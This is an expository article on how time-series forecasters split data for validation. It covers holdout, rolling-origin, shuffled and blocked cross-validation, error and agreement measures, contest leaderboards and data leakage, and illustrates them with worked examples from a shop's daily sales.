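# Validation splits for time-series forecasting, and how well validation error predicts test error

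## What validation error and test error measure

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales, the hourly load on a power grid, or a country's quarterly output. Time-series forecasting predicts later values from earlier ones. Forecasters can't score a forecast until the values it predicts are known, so they evaluate candidate models on past data. They withhold a stretch of that data, have each model forecast it, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The validation split is the choice of which stretch to withhold, and the validation error is a model's error on that stretch.

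Forecasters use validation error to choose which model to deploy and to tell the people who rely on the forecasts how large the errors will probably be. A split can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

### Origins, horizons, and local and global models

The last moment whose data a forecast may use is its forecast origin. The horizon, written *h*, is the number of steps past the origin that the forecast covers. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as

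$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where *t* is the origin, $\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything known by then, *g* is the model and θ stands for the parameters that training has set. A supermarket that orders on Monday night the bread it will sell on Thursday has Monday as its origin and a horizon of 3. By Thursday it will know Tuesday's sales, but the forecast cannot use them. Many models are autoregressive, which means that $\mathcal{X}_t$ holds only the last few values of the series itself, called its lags.

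A retail chain with 3,000 products can fit 3,000 local models, each on one product's history, or a single global model on all the histories together. The global model still forecasts bread from bread's own recent sales, but it uses the same rule for every product to turn recent sales into a forecast. It can also forecast a product that was not in its training data, so its test error may cover familiar series, new ones or a mixture. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) uses a mixture in its main experiment, where the models train on a random 70% of the series and the final score covers all of them.

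A series is stationary when the statistical properties of a window do not depend on when the window occurs. Trends, seasonality and sudden breaks all make a series non-stationary. Validation error is most reliable as a guide to test error when the series is stationary, because the validation period then differs from the future only by chance.

### Training, validation and test data

Forecasters fit a model's parameters to training data. Error on that data is a poor guide to future error, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the data, including its noise. To compare models or tune one model's settings, forecasters use error on a later validation window that the model did not train on. The test period comes after the validation window, and forecasters use it to measure the final score after they have made every choice.

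Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, use a layout that is typical of the research. They set aside the last 30% of each series for the final score. In the simplest of the schemes they compare, the first 70% of what remains is for training and the rest for validation. With 1,000 days of data, a model trains on days 1 to 490 and gets its validation error on days 491 to 700. It then trains again on all 700 days, and days 701 to 1,000 supply its test error. (They call that last stretch the validation set, and the literature is inconsistent about this.)

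Even a faultless procedure would not make validation error and test error equal, because they come from two fitted versions of the model, one trained on more data than the other, and they cover different days.

Test error is itself an estimate, although studies of validation usually treat it as the truth. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the loss on a test sample from the population loss it approximates, which is the average over everything the data source could produce. This distinction is harder to apply in forecasting, because a non-stationary series has no fixed population to average over and there is only one run of history. Hewamalage and colleagues give the extreme case of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. The best possible forecast is the naive one, which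 repeats the last known value, so any model that beats it on a test period does so by luck. When a study reports that validation picked the "wrong" model, the result may therefore be partly due to chance in the test period.

### RMSE and MASE

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. The root mean squared error (RMSE) summarises *n* of them as

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} e_t^2}$$

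Squaring makes large misses count for more than their share. The result is in the units of the series, which is convenient for one product and a nuisance for many, because in an average over products the big sellers drown out the rest. Percentage errors avoid the units but break down when the actual value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show this with ordinary data such as Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant, and propose the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead:

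$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} |e_t|}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

*Q* is the average miss of the naive forecast, one step ahead, over the *T* training values.

Suppose a shop sold 20, 22, 21 and 24 loaves on four days. The absolute day-to-day changes are 2, 1 and 3, and their average, *Q*, is 2. A model forecasts 25, 24 and 26 for the next three days, and the shop sells 26, 22 and 32. The errors are 1, −2 and 6. Their squares average 13.67, so the RMSE is 3.70 loaves. The absolute errors average 3, so the MASE is 3/2 = 1.5.

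The MASE here is above 1 even though the forecast is no worse than the naive forecast, because *Q* measures one-step errors and these forecasts reach three days ahead. The naive forecast from the same origin is 24 on all three days, and its MASE is 2.

A second model with errors of 3, −3 and 4 has an RMSE of 3.37, which is better than the first model's, but a MASE of 1.67, which is worse. Which model is best therefore depends on the error measure, and comparing validation with test results makes sense only if both use the same one. MASE also has variants. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, for example, compute a single *Q* for all their series together, from a naive forecast that repeats the value one season back, so that scores stay comparable when different series are in different validation sets.

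### Public and private leaderboards

Forecasting contests use the same arrangement. On Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning contests, the organisers divide the test data into two parts, and contestants submit forecasts for both without seeing the answers. The server scores both parts at once but shows only the scores on the first. Those scores make up the public leaderboard, which contestants can watch and respond to throughout the contest. The scores on the second part stay hidden until the end, when they form the private leaderboard, which determines the winners.

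Most Kaggle contests divide the test data into public and private sets at random, but time-series contests divide it by date, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for contestants. With a random division, an entry's public and private scores differ mainly because of sampling noise or because the contestant has fitted the entry to the public score. With a division by date, they can also differ because conditions changed between the two periods.

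A public leaderboard works as one more validation window, shared by all contestants, and the private one works as the test period. Packt's handbook calls a contestant's public position "only roughly indicative". Before the competition closes, each contestant picks a few entries, usually two, for the final scoring. Rules vary by platform. In the forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, a DrivenData organiser explains that the platform's public score generally uses a third to a half of the test data and the final score uses all of it. The two rankings share data, so they will agree more closely than two rankings on separate data would.

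The error measure also varies between contests. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviews six contests that used five different measures between them, with horizons from one to 39 weeks.

### Five measures of agreement

Let $V_m$ be the validation error of model *m*, $T_m$ its test error, and *M* the number of candidate models.

**Estimation error** is $V_m - T_m$. A negative value means that validation was too optimistic. Positive and negative values cancel in an average, so studies usually report the mean absolute estimation error:

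$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |V_m - T_m|$$

**The rate of over-optimism** is the share of models whose validation error came out lower than their test error:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[V_m < T_m]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is a count, so an undershoot of 0.01 has the same weight as an undershoot of 5.

**Rank correlation** ignores the sizes of the errors and compares the two orders. If $d_m$ is the difference between a model's place on validation data and its place on test data, Spearman's coefficient (without ties) is

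$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, when validation and test rank the models in opposite orders, to 1, when the rankings are identical. The main alternative, Kendall's τ, compares models in pairs. It is the number of pairs that validation orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. This makes τ easy to interpret because the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out. Both coefficients penalise a swap at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top, which is a weakness here because the models at the bottom are unlikely to be deployed.

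**Selection accuracy** looks only at the top. Let $\hat{m}$ be the model with the lowest validation error and $m^*$ the one with the lowest test error. Over *D* series or datasets, selection accuracy is the share in which they are the same model:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}[\hat{m}_d = m^*_d]$$

The figure depends heavily on the number of candidate models. A random choice finds the best of 10 models 10% of the time and the best of 50 models 2% of the time. The measure is also harsh, because choosing a model only slightly worse than the best counts as a complete failure.

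**Regret** puts a price on the failure:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left(T_{d,\hat{m}_d} - T_{d,m^*_d}\right)$$

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) expresses regret as a percentage of the best model's error. It reports one average over the series where the choice was wrong and another over all series, with zeros for the right choices, so anyone comparing studies has to check which average each one uses. Regret also depends on the pool of candidates, so a scheme that picks the best of ten bad models has zero regret. In the 2026 study by Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, each validation scheme tunes the models differently and so produces its own pool, and they measure the scheme's regret against the best model in that pool. A scheme with low regret in that study may not have a low test error, which they report separately.

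### Four models and two validation schemes

A diagram in the 2021 study shows how these measures can give different results. The example below follows the same pattern with invented numbers. Four models have test errors of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and two validation schemes each produce estimates of those errors.

| | Test error | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 10.9 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 10.6 | 9 |
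| Model 3 | 12 | 12.6 | 10 |
| Model 4 | 13 | 12.4 | 11 |
| Mean absolute estimation error | | 0.625 | 2 |
| Rate of over-optimism | | 50% | 100% |
| Spearman's ρ | | 0.6 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lowest validation error | | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| Regret | | 1 | 0 |

Scheme A's validation errors are, on average, less than a third as far from the test errors as Scheme B's, but the model with the lowest validation error under Scheme A is only the second best on the test set. Scheme B's validation error is too low by 2 for every model, so it still ranks all the models correctly.

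The reason is simple algebra. Suppose model 1 is truly better than model 2. Validation puts them in the wrong order only if

$$(V_1 - T_1) - (V_2 - T_2) > T_2 - T_1$$

that is, if the difference between their estimation errors is larger than the true gap between the models. Whatever error the two have in common drops out. Under scheme A the estimation errors of models 1 and 2 are 0.9 and −0.4. They differ by 1.3, the true gap is 1, and the order flips. Under scheme B the difference is zero, and it would still be zero if every score were too low by 5. The inequality also shows why close races are fragile: as the true gap shrinks, smaller and smaller discrepancies are enough to reverse it.

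### What tuning, reporting and contests each need

Someone tuning a model, say by choosing how many lags it uses, needs validation error to rank the best candidates correctly and can ignore its level. Scheme B is better for this purpose. Regret is the main measure to use, and selection accuracy is a stricter one. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, a study of air-pollution forecasts, Monahan and da Silva (2026) call model choice the decision question and distinguish it from the estimation question of whether the error figure is right. They note that a biased procedure can preserve the correct ranking, and that two procedures with reasonable error estimates can still rank different models first.

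Scheme A is better than scheme B for reporting expected accuracy. If a warehouse uses scheme B, it will size its reserve stock for an error of 8, meet an error of 10, and run out more often than it planned. Scheme A would have given it a slightly worse model but a much more accurate estimate, 10.6 against an actual error of 11. The mean absolute estimation error matters here, and so does the sign, because an estimate that is too low often does more harm than one that is too high. If earlier periods had shown that scheme B's estimates were always 2 too low, the warehouse could add 2 and have both the better model and an accurate estimate. No such correction would work for scheme A, because its estimates are too high for some models and too low for others.

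In a contest, only a model's rank against other people's models matters. Suppose the four models belong to four contestants and scheme A is the public leaderboard. The leader then finishes second and loses the prize, with a regret of 1. In a crowded field, a much smaller regret could lose it. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many entries have nearly equal scores, noise alone can change ranks a lot even if no score changes much. They therefore compare scores rather than ranks, which is sensible in a study of overfitting, but contestants are still judged by rank. Being allowed two nominations helps somewhat. If all four models belonged to one contestant who chose by scheme A, that contestant would nominate models 2 and 1, and the best model would still be in the final scoring.

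## Splits that keep the order of time

Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, observed that researchers had considered which series and error measures to use in their tests, but had not formally analysed how they split the data. Tashman distinguishes a fixed origin, where every forecast starts from the same moment, from a rolling origin, where the origin moves forward and the model forecasts again from each new position. For a single series, Tashman recommends rolling origins, several test periods, and re-estimating the model along the way. Few forecasting programs of the time could do this adequately.

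Rolling-origin evaluation is now common and is also called time-series cross-validation, walk-forward validation, prequential evaluation or backtesting. In every version, the model trains only on data from before the window it forecasts, whereas in k-fold cross-validation it also trains on later data.

### The single holdout

The simplest scheme uses one origin:

1. Set the origin one horizon before the end of the series.
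2. Train each candidate model on the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the window after the origin and compute each candidate's error.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest error.

Suppose a shop has 1,941 days of sales and needs forecasts for the next 28 days. The candidate models train on days 1 to 1,913, and the holdout is days 1,914 to 1,941. This scheme requires the least computation because each model is fitted only once.

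Its weakness is that it gives only one forecast for each step of the horizon. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden change of level in those 28 days can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. A longer window from the same origin would supply more errors, but the added ones would come from forecasts further ahead, which can depend on different features of the series. Hewamalage and colleagues compare forecasts one step and 400 steps ahead. Recent movements may dominate the first, while only trend and season may matter for the second, so a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

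### Rolling origin

With a rolling origin, the forecaster repeats the holdout at several points in the series:

1. Choose the number of windows, and set the first origin far enough back to fit them all in.
2. Train each candidate on everything from the start of the series to the origin.
3. Forecast the next *h* steps and record the errors.
4. Move the origin forward and repeat steps 2 and 3 until a window reaches the end of the series.
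5. Average each candidate's errors over the windows and choose the lowest.

This version has an expanding training set. With a sliding training set, the candidates in step 2 train on a fixed number of the most recent observations instead, so the oldest ones drop out as the origin advances. The table shows both versions for the shop, with four windows and a sliding training set of 730 days. The two right-hand columns show invented errors for two models under the expanding version.

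| Origin | Trains on (expanding) | Trains on (sliding) | Validates on | RMSE, model A | RMSE, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,829 | 1–1,829 | 1,100–1,829 | 1,830–1,857 | 20 | 22 |
| 1,857 | 1–1,857 | 1,128–1,857 | 1,858–1,885 | 20 | 22 |
| 1,885 | 1–1,885 | 1,156–1,885 | 1,886–1,913 | 20 | 22 |
| 1,913 | 1–1,913 | 1,184–1,913 | 1,914–1,941 | 30 | 25 |

The validation data from one round becomes training data in the next. This is legitimate because the shop would know those sales by the later forecast origin.

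The average of the four RMSEs is 22.5 for model A and 22.75 for model B, so A wins. A single holdout on the last window would have chosen B. The result also depends on the averaging method. If the forecaster pools all 112 squared errors before taking the square root of their mean, A scores 22.9 and B scores 22.8, so B wins. Pooling gives more weight to A's bad month. A third method ranks the models within each window and averages the ranks. A then wins with an average rank of 1.25 against 1.75, because ranks don't reflect the size of its error in the bad month. In their 2021 study, Cerqueira and colleagues compared average ranks with average errors on 3,111 series and found little difference in the quality of the choices.

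All three methods treat old and recent windows alike. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) studies weights that shrink with age, so that each window counts ρ times as much as the one after it. Setting ρ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 0 leaves only the last window, as in the holdout. With ρ at one half, the four windows get weights of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, and model B has the lower average error, 23.6 against 25.3.

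Whether such weights help depends on how the data change over time. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weights were slow to reflect the change. In data on flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons, and equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. In both datasets, a decay rate fixed in advance was never the worst of the three options. However, Baranovski had many separate observations in each period. A forecaster with one short series has much noisier windows, which is a reason to keep the weights closer to equal.

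### How much history to train on

The choice between an expanding and a sliding training set should normally follow the plan for deployment. *Model validation*, an online text on time series, gives the example of daily securities prices, where analysts often fit models to about one year of returns because older data may be out of date. It warns that an expanding scheme could test models fitted to more than ten years of prices, which nobody would use in practice.

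The effect of dropping old data also depends on the model. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, gives older observations less and less weight, so dropping the oldest ones changes almost nothing. A regression that weights all its training data equally is more affected by old patterns that no longer hold. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, favors expanding training sets when speed is not a problem and more history improves accuracy.

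A sliding training set can also be too short. Cerqueira and colleagues divided each series into ten blocks and, in their sliding scheme, trained on only one block at a time. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the regret was 1.70% of the best model's error, against 1.39% for the expanding scheme. An analyst can also adjust the training length until a favoured model comes out best, so economists have developed tests that do not depend on a single choice of length, such as those in Inoue and Rossi's *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (2011).

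### Data-poor early rounds, and trimming them

In the shop's four rounds, the expanding training set grows by less than 5%, from 1,829 days to 1,913. Many rolling schemes start validating much earlier in the history. For example, the shop could split its history into ten blocks of about 194 days, train on the first and validate on the second, then train on the first two and validate on the third, and so on. The last of these nine rounds would have nine times as much training data as the first.

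Models with many parameters suffer most from a small training set. For independent observations, Baranovski bounds the extra loss from fitting a model to *N* observations by an expression that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, with a larger constant for more complex models. A made-up example with the same shape shows the consequence. Let a simple model have an expected error of $10 + 20/\sqrt{N}$ and a flexible one $9 + 50/\sqrt{N}$:

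| | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| First round (194 days) | 11.44 | 12.59 |
| Average of all nine rounds | 10.75 | 10.88 |
| Average of the last six rounds | 10.58 | 10.45 |
| All 1,941 days | 10.45 | 10.13 |

The flexible model is more accurate when trained on the full history, as it would be in deployment, but the average over nine rounds favours the simple model. More rounds of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because it is systematic. Both models' average errors are also higher than their errors would be with all the data. Hewamalage and colleagues report that evaluation with an expanding training set tends to overestimate error.

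The trimmed scheme follows the same procedure but leaves the earliest rounds out of the average. Cerqueira and colleagues keep the last 60% of rounds, which reverses the choice in the example.

Their evidence on real data is more mixed. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, trimming reduced regret from 1.44% to 1.30% when they averaged ranks, but made no difference when they averaged errors (1.39% either way). On the 2,740 longer series, the untrimmed version did better, with a regret of 0.24% against 0.30% when they averaged errors. This may be because even the first block of a long series holds enough data to train on, so trimming removes useful windows and corrects very little. The case for trimming is therefore strongest when the first training sets are small and the candidates differ in how much data they need. The R function `tsCV`, described in R Documentation's *Time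 series cross-validation*, can skip an initial period, but by default it skips nothing.

### Holdout at random origins

Repeated holdout avoids the growing training set in another way:

1. Fix the length of the training set and of the validation window.
2. Draw an origin at random from those that leave room for both.
3. Train each candidate on the stretch before the origin and validate it on the stretch after.
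4. Repeat with new draws and average the errors.

Cerqueira and colleagues use this scheme in their 2019 and 2021 studies. In 2021 they train on 60% of the series, validate on the next 10%, and repeat this ten times. For the shop, 60% is 1,165 days. With a 28-day validation window, the origin can fall anywhere from day 1,165 to day 1,913. If the origin drawn is day 1,400, the model is trained on days 236 to 1,400 and validated on days 1,401 to 1,428.

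Every round has the same amount of training data, but none has more than 60% of the history, and some windows may be over two years old. Random windows can also overlap or leave out the most recent months.

### Refitting at each origin or only updating the inputs

When the origin moves, the forecaster can, in Tashman's terms, either recalibrate the model or only update it. Recalibrating means estimating the parameters again, while updating means feeding the model the new observations as inputs. In the formula $\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$, updating changes $\mathcal{X}_t$ but not θ. If a shop model is only updated, in the fourth round it still has the parameters it learned from days 1 to 1,829, but its lags include sales up to day 1,913.

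Forecasters usually refit classical models such as exponential smoothing at every origin. Hewamalage and colleagues note that with machine-learning models, it is more common to update the inputs and retrain only occasionally. With 50 candidates and four rounds, refitting every round takes 200 fits, while fitting each candidate once and then only updating its inputs takes 50.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are retrained less often. One of the two datasets was 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition, with a 28-day horizon and forecast origins one day apart over a year. Zanotti retrained global models on schedules ranging from weekly to never. Models that were never retrained lost less than 5% in point accuracy compared with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining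 often cut computing time by about 75%, and no retraining by about 90%, although deep-learning models saved less. On weekly sales from online sellers, less frequent retraining improved the point forecasts.

These were retail series with stable demand, and Zanotti warns that the result may not hold where patterns shift. Global models may also be a favourable case, since *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, a 2025 follow-up, finds that they tolerate infrequent retraining better than local models do. A loss of up to 5% hardly matters for a rough estimate of the error, but it is many times the typical regret in the 2021 study, so it could easily reorder close candidates if some models lose accuracy faster than others. In Zanotti's data, CatBoost was less stable than the other models. The safest course is to retrain during validation as often as the deployed model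 will be retrained.

*NeuralProphet* (2021), a paper on the forecasting package of the same name, describes a compromise that produces many forecasts from five fits. It uses five expanding training sets, each followed by a test block with 10% of the data. The model trains once on each training set, then forecasts from successive origins in the test block, using new inputs without refitting.

### Overlapping or separate windows

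The shop's four windows don't overlap because the origin moves 28 days at a time. If it moved one day at a time from day 1,829 to day 1,913, there would be 85 windows and 2,380 forecast errors instead of 112. The errors would still cover the same 112 days of sales, so they would provide much less than 21 times as much evidence. The documentation of a Python library, Yohou's *model selection*, describes the trade-off as finer-grained evaluation in exchange for correlated scores. The days would also count unequally, since day 1,857 would fall in 28 windows but days 1,830 and 1,941 in only one each.

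An advantage of overlapping windows is that they can start on different weekdays. The four separate windows all start on the same weekday, because 28 is a multiple of seven, so they can't reveal that a model forecasts badly from any other day. *Greykite* recommends a step of one in general. *Model validation* recommends matching the step to how the forecast will be used. Someone who forecasts the path of a hurricane every day should validate from every day, while a grocer who orders each Wednesday for the week from Friday should move the origin a week at a time. For the shop, weekly steps would give 13 windows. Refitting 50 candidates at every origin would then take 650 fits, compared with 4,250 for daily steps.

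The forecast windows can also shrink at the end of the series. Svetunkov gives an example with 25 observations and a three-step horizon, where the last two origins forecast only two steps and one step. This uses the latest data more fully, but it produces eight errors at one step ahead and only six at three steps ahead, so a plain average gives more weight to the short horizon.

### The final refit

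Before the real forecast, the shop would refit its chosen model to days 1 to 1,941, or to days 1,212 to 1,941 with the sliding version, and then forecast days 1,942 to 1,969. Without this step, the model would not be fitted to the most recent four weeks, which are often the most informative.

The deployed model has therefore not been validated. Validation tested a type of model and its settings on earlier data, and the refit applies the same settings to a training set that no round used. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, notes that the refit "does not create a new performance estimate". The forecaster has to assume that the refitted model will work about as well as the validated ones. This is a modest assumption for the shop, whose final training set is only 1.5% larger than the one in the last round. It is a larger assumption after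 a holdout of 30% of the series, because the refit then adds 43% more training data. The extra data will usually help, but if it contains a recording error or a freak event, the validation scores will not reflect the damage.

Refitting also causes a difficulty for models that use early stopping, where training halts once the error on validation data stops improving. The refit leaves no validation data, so the forecaster has to carry over the number of training steps from the earlier rounds, as *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, points out. That study instead averages the predictions of the models from all its cross-validation rounds. In k-fold cross-validation, those models have together trained on every observation. But with a rolling origin, none of the shop's four models has trained on days 1,914 to 1,941, so averaging their predictions would still leave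 the latest month out of training.

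## Shuffled and blocked cross-validation, and leakage across the cut

A rolling origin validates only on the later part of a series, while *k*-fold cross-validation validates on all of it. The forecaster divides the observations into *k* folds, trains on all but one, validates on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for validation. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data. In the standard version, the forecaster shuffles the observations first, so each fold is a random sample.

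For an autoregressive model, an observation is a row that holds a target value and its lags. If the shop's model uses seven lags, the row for day 1,000 has that day's sales as its target and the sales of days 993 to 999 as its inputs. When the model forecasts day 1,000 after shuffling, its training data will usually include the rows for days 999 and 1,001.

### Why neighbouring observations matter

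Let $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the predictable part of observation *i* and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat{\mu}_{-i}$ be the forecast from a model trained without that observation. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, expands the squared validation error, which has the expected value

$$\sigma^2 + E\left[(\mu_i - \hat{\mu}_{-i})^2\right] - 2E\left[\hat{\mu}_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i\right]$$

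The noise variance is the same for every model. The middle term measures how far the model is from the predictable part, and should determine which model is chosen. The last term is zero for independent data, because the noise in a held-out observation is unrelated to the data used to train the model. But if a heatwave raises ice-cream sales for a week, a flexible model can learn the effect from the training days on either side of a validation day and reproduce it there, which makes the validation error too low. The error falls most for the models that best reproduce nearby values, so the ranking can change too. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) warns that positive autocorrelation (similarity between nearby values) leads to the selection of overly complex models.

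*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme case. Li generated 3,000 days of random returns, which cannot be predicted, and had a model forecast the total return over the next 20 days from four moving averages of past returns. The model looked up the training day with the most similar moving averages and used that day's 20-day total as its forecast. Moving averages change slowly, so the most similar day was often an adjacent one, and the totals of adjacent days share 19 of their 20 returns. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 with shuffled five-fold cross-validation and 0.004 with five contiguous blocks.

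### The exception for autoregressive models

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that shuffled k-fold is valid for a purely autoregressive model with uncorrelated errors. "Purely" means that the inputs are lags of the series itself, without prices, weather or other outside variables. The argument runs as follows:

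1. Each row contains all the inputs that the model needs for its forecast, so the rows can be fitted in any order.
2. If the model has enough lags, it captures everything in the past that helps to predict the target. Sales on day 1,000 still resemble sales on day 999, but the lags account for the resemblance. The errors that remain in different rows are uncorrelated.
3. Training on the neighbouring rows therefore gives the model no information about the noise in the held-out row, and the last term in the formula disappears.
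4. In a stationary series, the relation between lags and target is the same in the middle as at the end. Predicting a held-out day from the seven days before it is then the same task as predicting tomorrow from the latest seven days.

The condition holds, for example, when the candidate model includes a more appropriate model as a special case, just as a model with ten lags includes one with seven. Bergmeir and colleagues note that this is very common with machine-learning methods. In their experiments, k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with validation on the end of the series and with schemes that drop neighbouring observations.

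Lusompa objects to the third step because the held-out value is also an input in later rows. For example, sales on day 1,000 are a lag in the rows for days 1,001 to 1,007. The fitted coefficients therefore depend on that day's noise even though its own row is missing. For a model with one lag, Lusompa shows that the last term is generally not zero in a finite sample, except for the final observation. The bias disappears as the series grows. The note corrects the theory, but it does not estimate the size of the bias or show that anyone would choose a worse model in practice.

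The forecast horizon is a bigger restriction. If a model forecasts sales 28 days ahead directly, two forecasts made a day apart share 27 days of unforeseeable events, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect. The exception therefore covers only one-step forecasts, and direct forecasts over longer horizons need a gap between training and validation data.

### How an underfitted model breaks the argument

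Suppose daily sales vary around a fixed but unknown average with a variance of 1, and the correlation between sales *d* days apart is $0.9^d$. A model with one lag can capture this pattern. An underfitted candidate with no lags always forecasts the average of its training data.

With 100 days of data, leaving out one day at a time gives this candidate an expected squared error of 0.84, compared with 0.99 on the next day, so the validation error is about 15% too low. The training average tends to be closer to a held-out day because it includes similar days from both before and after it, but only from before the next day. If sales were independent from day to day, both errors would be 1.01.

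The ranking does not change here because the one-lag model has a squared error of only about 0.2. The choice of model is more likely to be wrong when all the candidates underfit by different amounts.

According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), the exception holds especially for overfitted models. This is compatible with the warning that autocorrelation favours overly complex models, because the two claims concern different kinds of complexity. A model with unnecessary lags still has uncorrelated errors, whereas a model without lags that fits a wiggly curve through time follows the autocorrelated noise itself.

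To check the condition, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a Ljung-Box test on the errors from held-out data. The forecaster puts the *n* errors back in time order, computes their autocorrelation $r_j$ at each lag *j* up to *m*, and combines them:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{r_j^2}{n-j}$$

A large *Q* means that the model has left a pattern in its errors, but how large *Q* must be depends on the number of lags tested. With 500 errors, an autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag 1 adds 11.3 to *Q*. That is far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a test of one lag, but a test of 24 lags can miss it because the threshold is 36.4. Caceres and Hyndman's R function, in *CVar {forecast}*, runs k-fold on autoregressive models and applies this test with 24 lags by default, so it's worth testing the first few lags separately.

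A model that fails needs more lags or a different validation scheme. Some models, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, cannot use shuffled folds at all, because they process a series in order and randomly held-out points leave gaps in it.

### Blocks, gaps and purging

Blocked k-fold cuts the series into contiguous parts without shuffling. Only observations near the edges of a held-out block then have close neighbours in the training data. Bergmeir and Benítez recommend this version in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*.

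Other schemes also drop the observations near the cut. *h*-block cross-validation validates on one observation and drops *h* observations on each side of it (*h* is the gap width, not the horizon). *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes this procedure for tuning models whose errors are correlated because of misspecification. *hv*-block cross-validation validates on a block of 2*v* + 1 observations, again with a gap on both sides.

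Purging and embargoes come from finance, where a target often spans several days. Suppose the shop forecasts total sales over the next 28 days. The row for day 770 has a target covering days 771 to 798, which overlaps the targets of a validation block that starts on day 777. Purging deletes such rows from the training data. An embargo widens the gap after the block, because the inputs of the training rows there still include sales from the validation period.

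The table shows one round of each scheme for the shop's 1,941 days.

| Scheme | Validates on | Drops | Trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 388 random days | nothing | the other 1,553 days |
| Blocked 5-fold | 777–1,164 | nothing | 1–776 and 1,165–1,941 |
| h-block, *h* = 30 | 1,000 | 30 days on each side | 1–969 and 1,031–1,941 |
| hv-block, *h* = 30, *v* = 14 | 986–1,014 | 30 days on each side | 1–955 and 1,045–1,941 |
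| Purged, with a 14-day embargo | 777–1,164 | 28 days before, 42 after | 1–748 and 1,207–1,941 |

Gaps do not prevent every leak. If the forecaster smooths or normalises the whole series before splitting it, each training value already contains some information from the validation data. Hewamalage and colleagues describe another leak, in global models trained on series that end at different dates. One product's training data can include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the model is supposed to forecast in another product's validation window. They also describe a day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole current day. It cannot run before midnight, which is too late for staff who leave at five.

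### The trade-off between training data, coverage and time order

Forecasters would like each model to train on most of the data, the validation windows to cover most of the history, and all training data to come before the validation data. Li proves that no scheme can achieve all three. Let α be the share of the series that the smallest training set uses, β the share that the validation windows cover together, and Λ the largest share that any round takes from after the start of its validation window. Then

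$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda$$

The proof is by counting. If the windows cover a share β of the series, at most a share 1 − β comes before the earliest validation observation. The round that validates on this observation trains on at least a share α of the series. If α is larger than 1 − β, the rest of the training data must come from after the observation, so Λ is at least α + β − 1.

With a strict time order, Λ is zero and α + β cannot exceed 1. The shop's four rolling windows reach this limit, with 94% of the data for training in the first round and 6% for validation. Five-fold cross-validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, so Λ must be at least 0.8.

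The inequality is correct and holds for any data and any model, but it is less restrictive than the paper's title suggests. A rolling origin over the shop's last 365 days leaves 1,576 days, or 81% of the data, to train the first model. That is slightly more than in five-fold cross-validation, and the validation windows still cover every season. Full coverage may not be desirable if sales from five years ago are of little use for predicting next month's. The conflict is serious mainly for short series.

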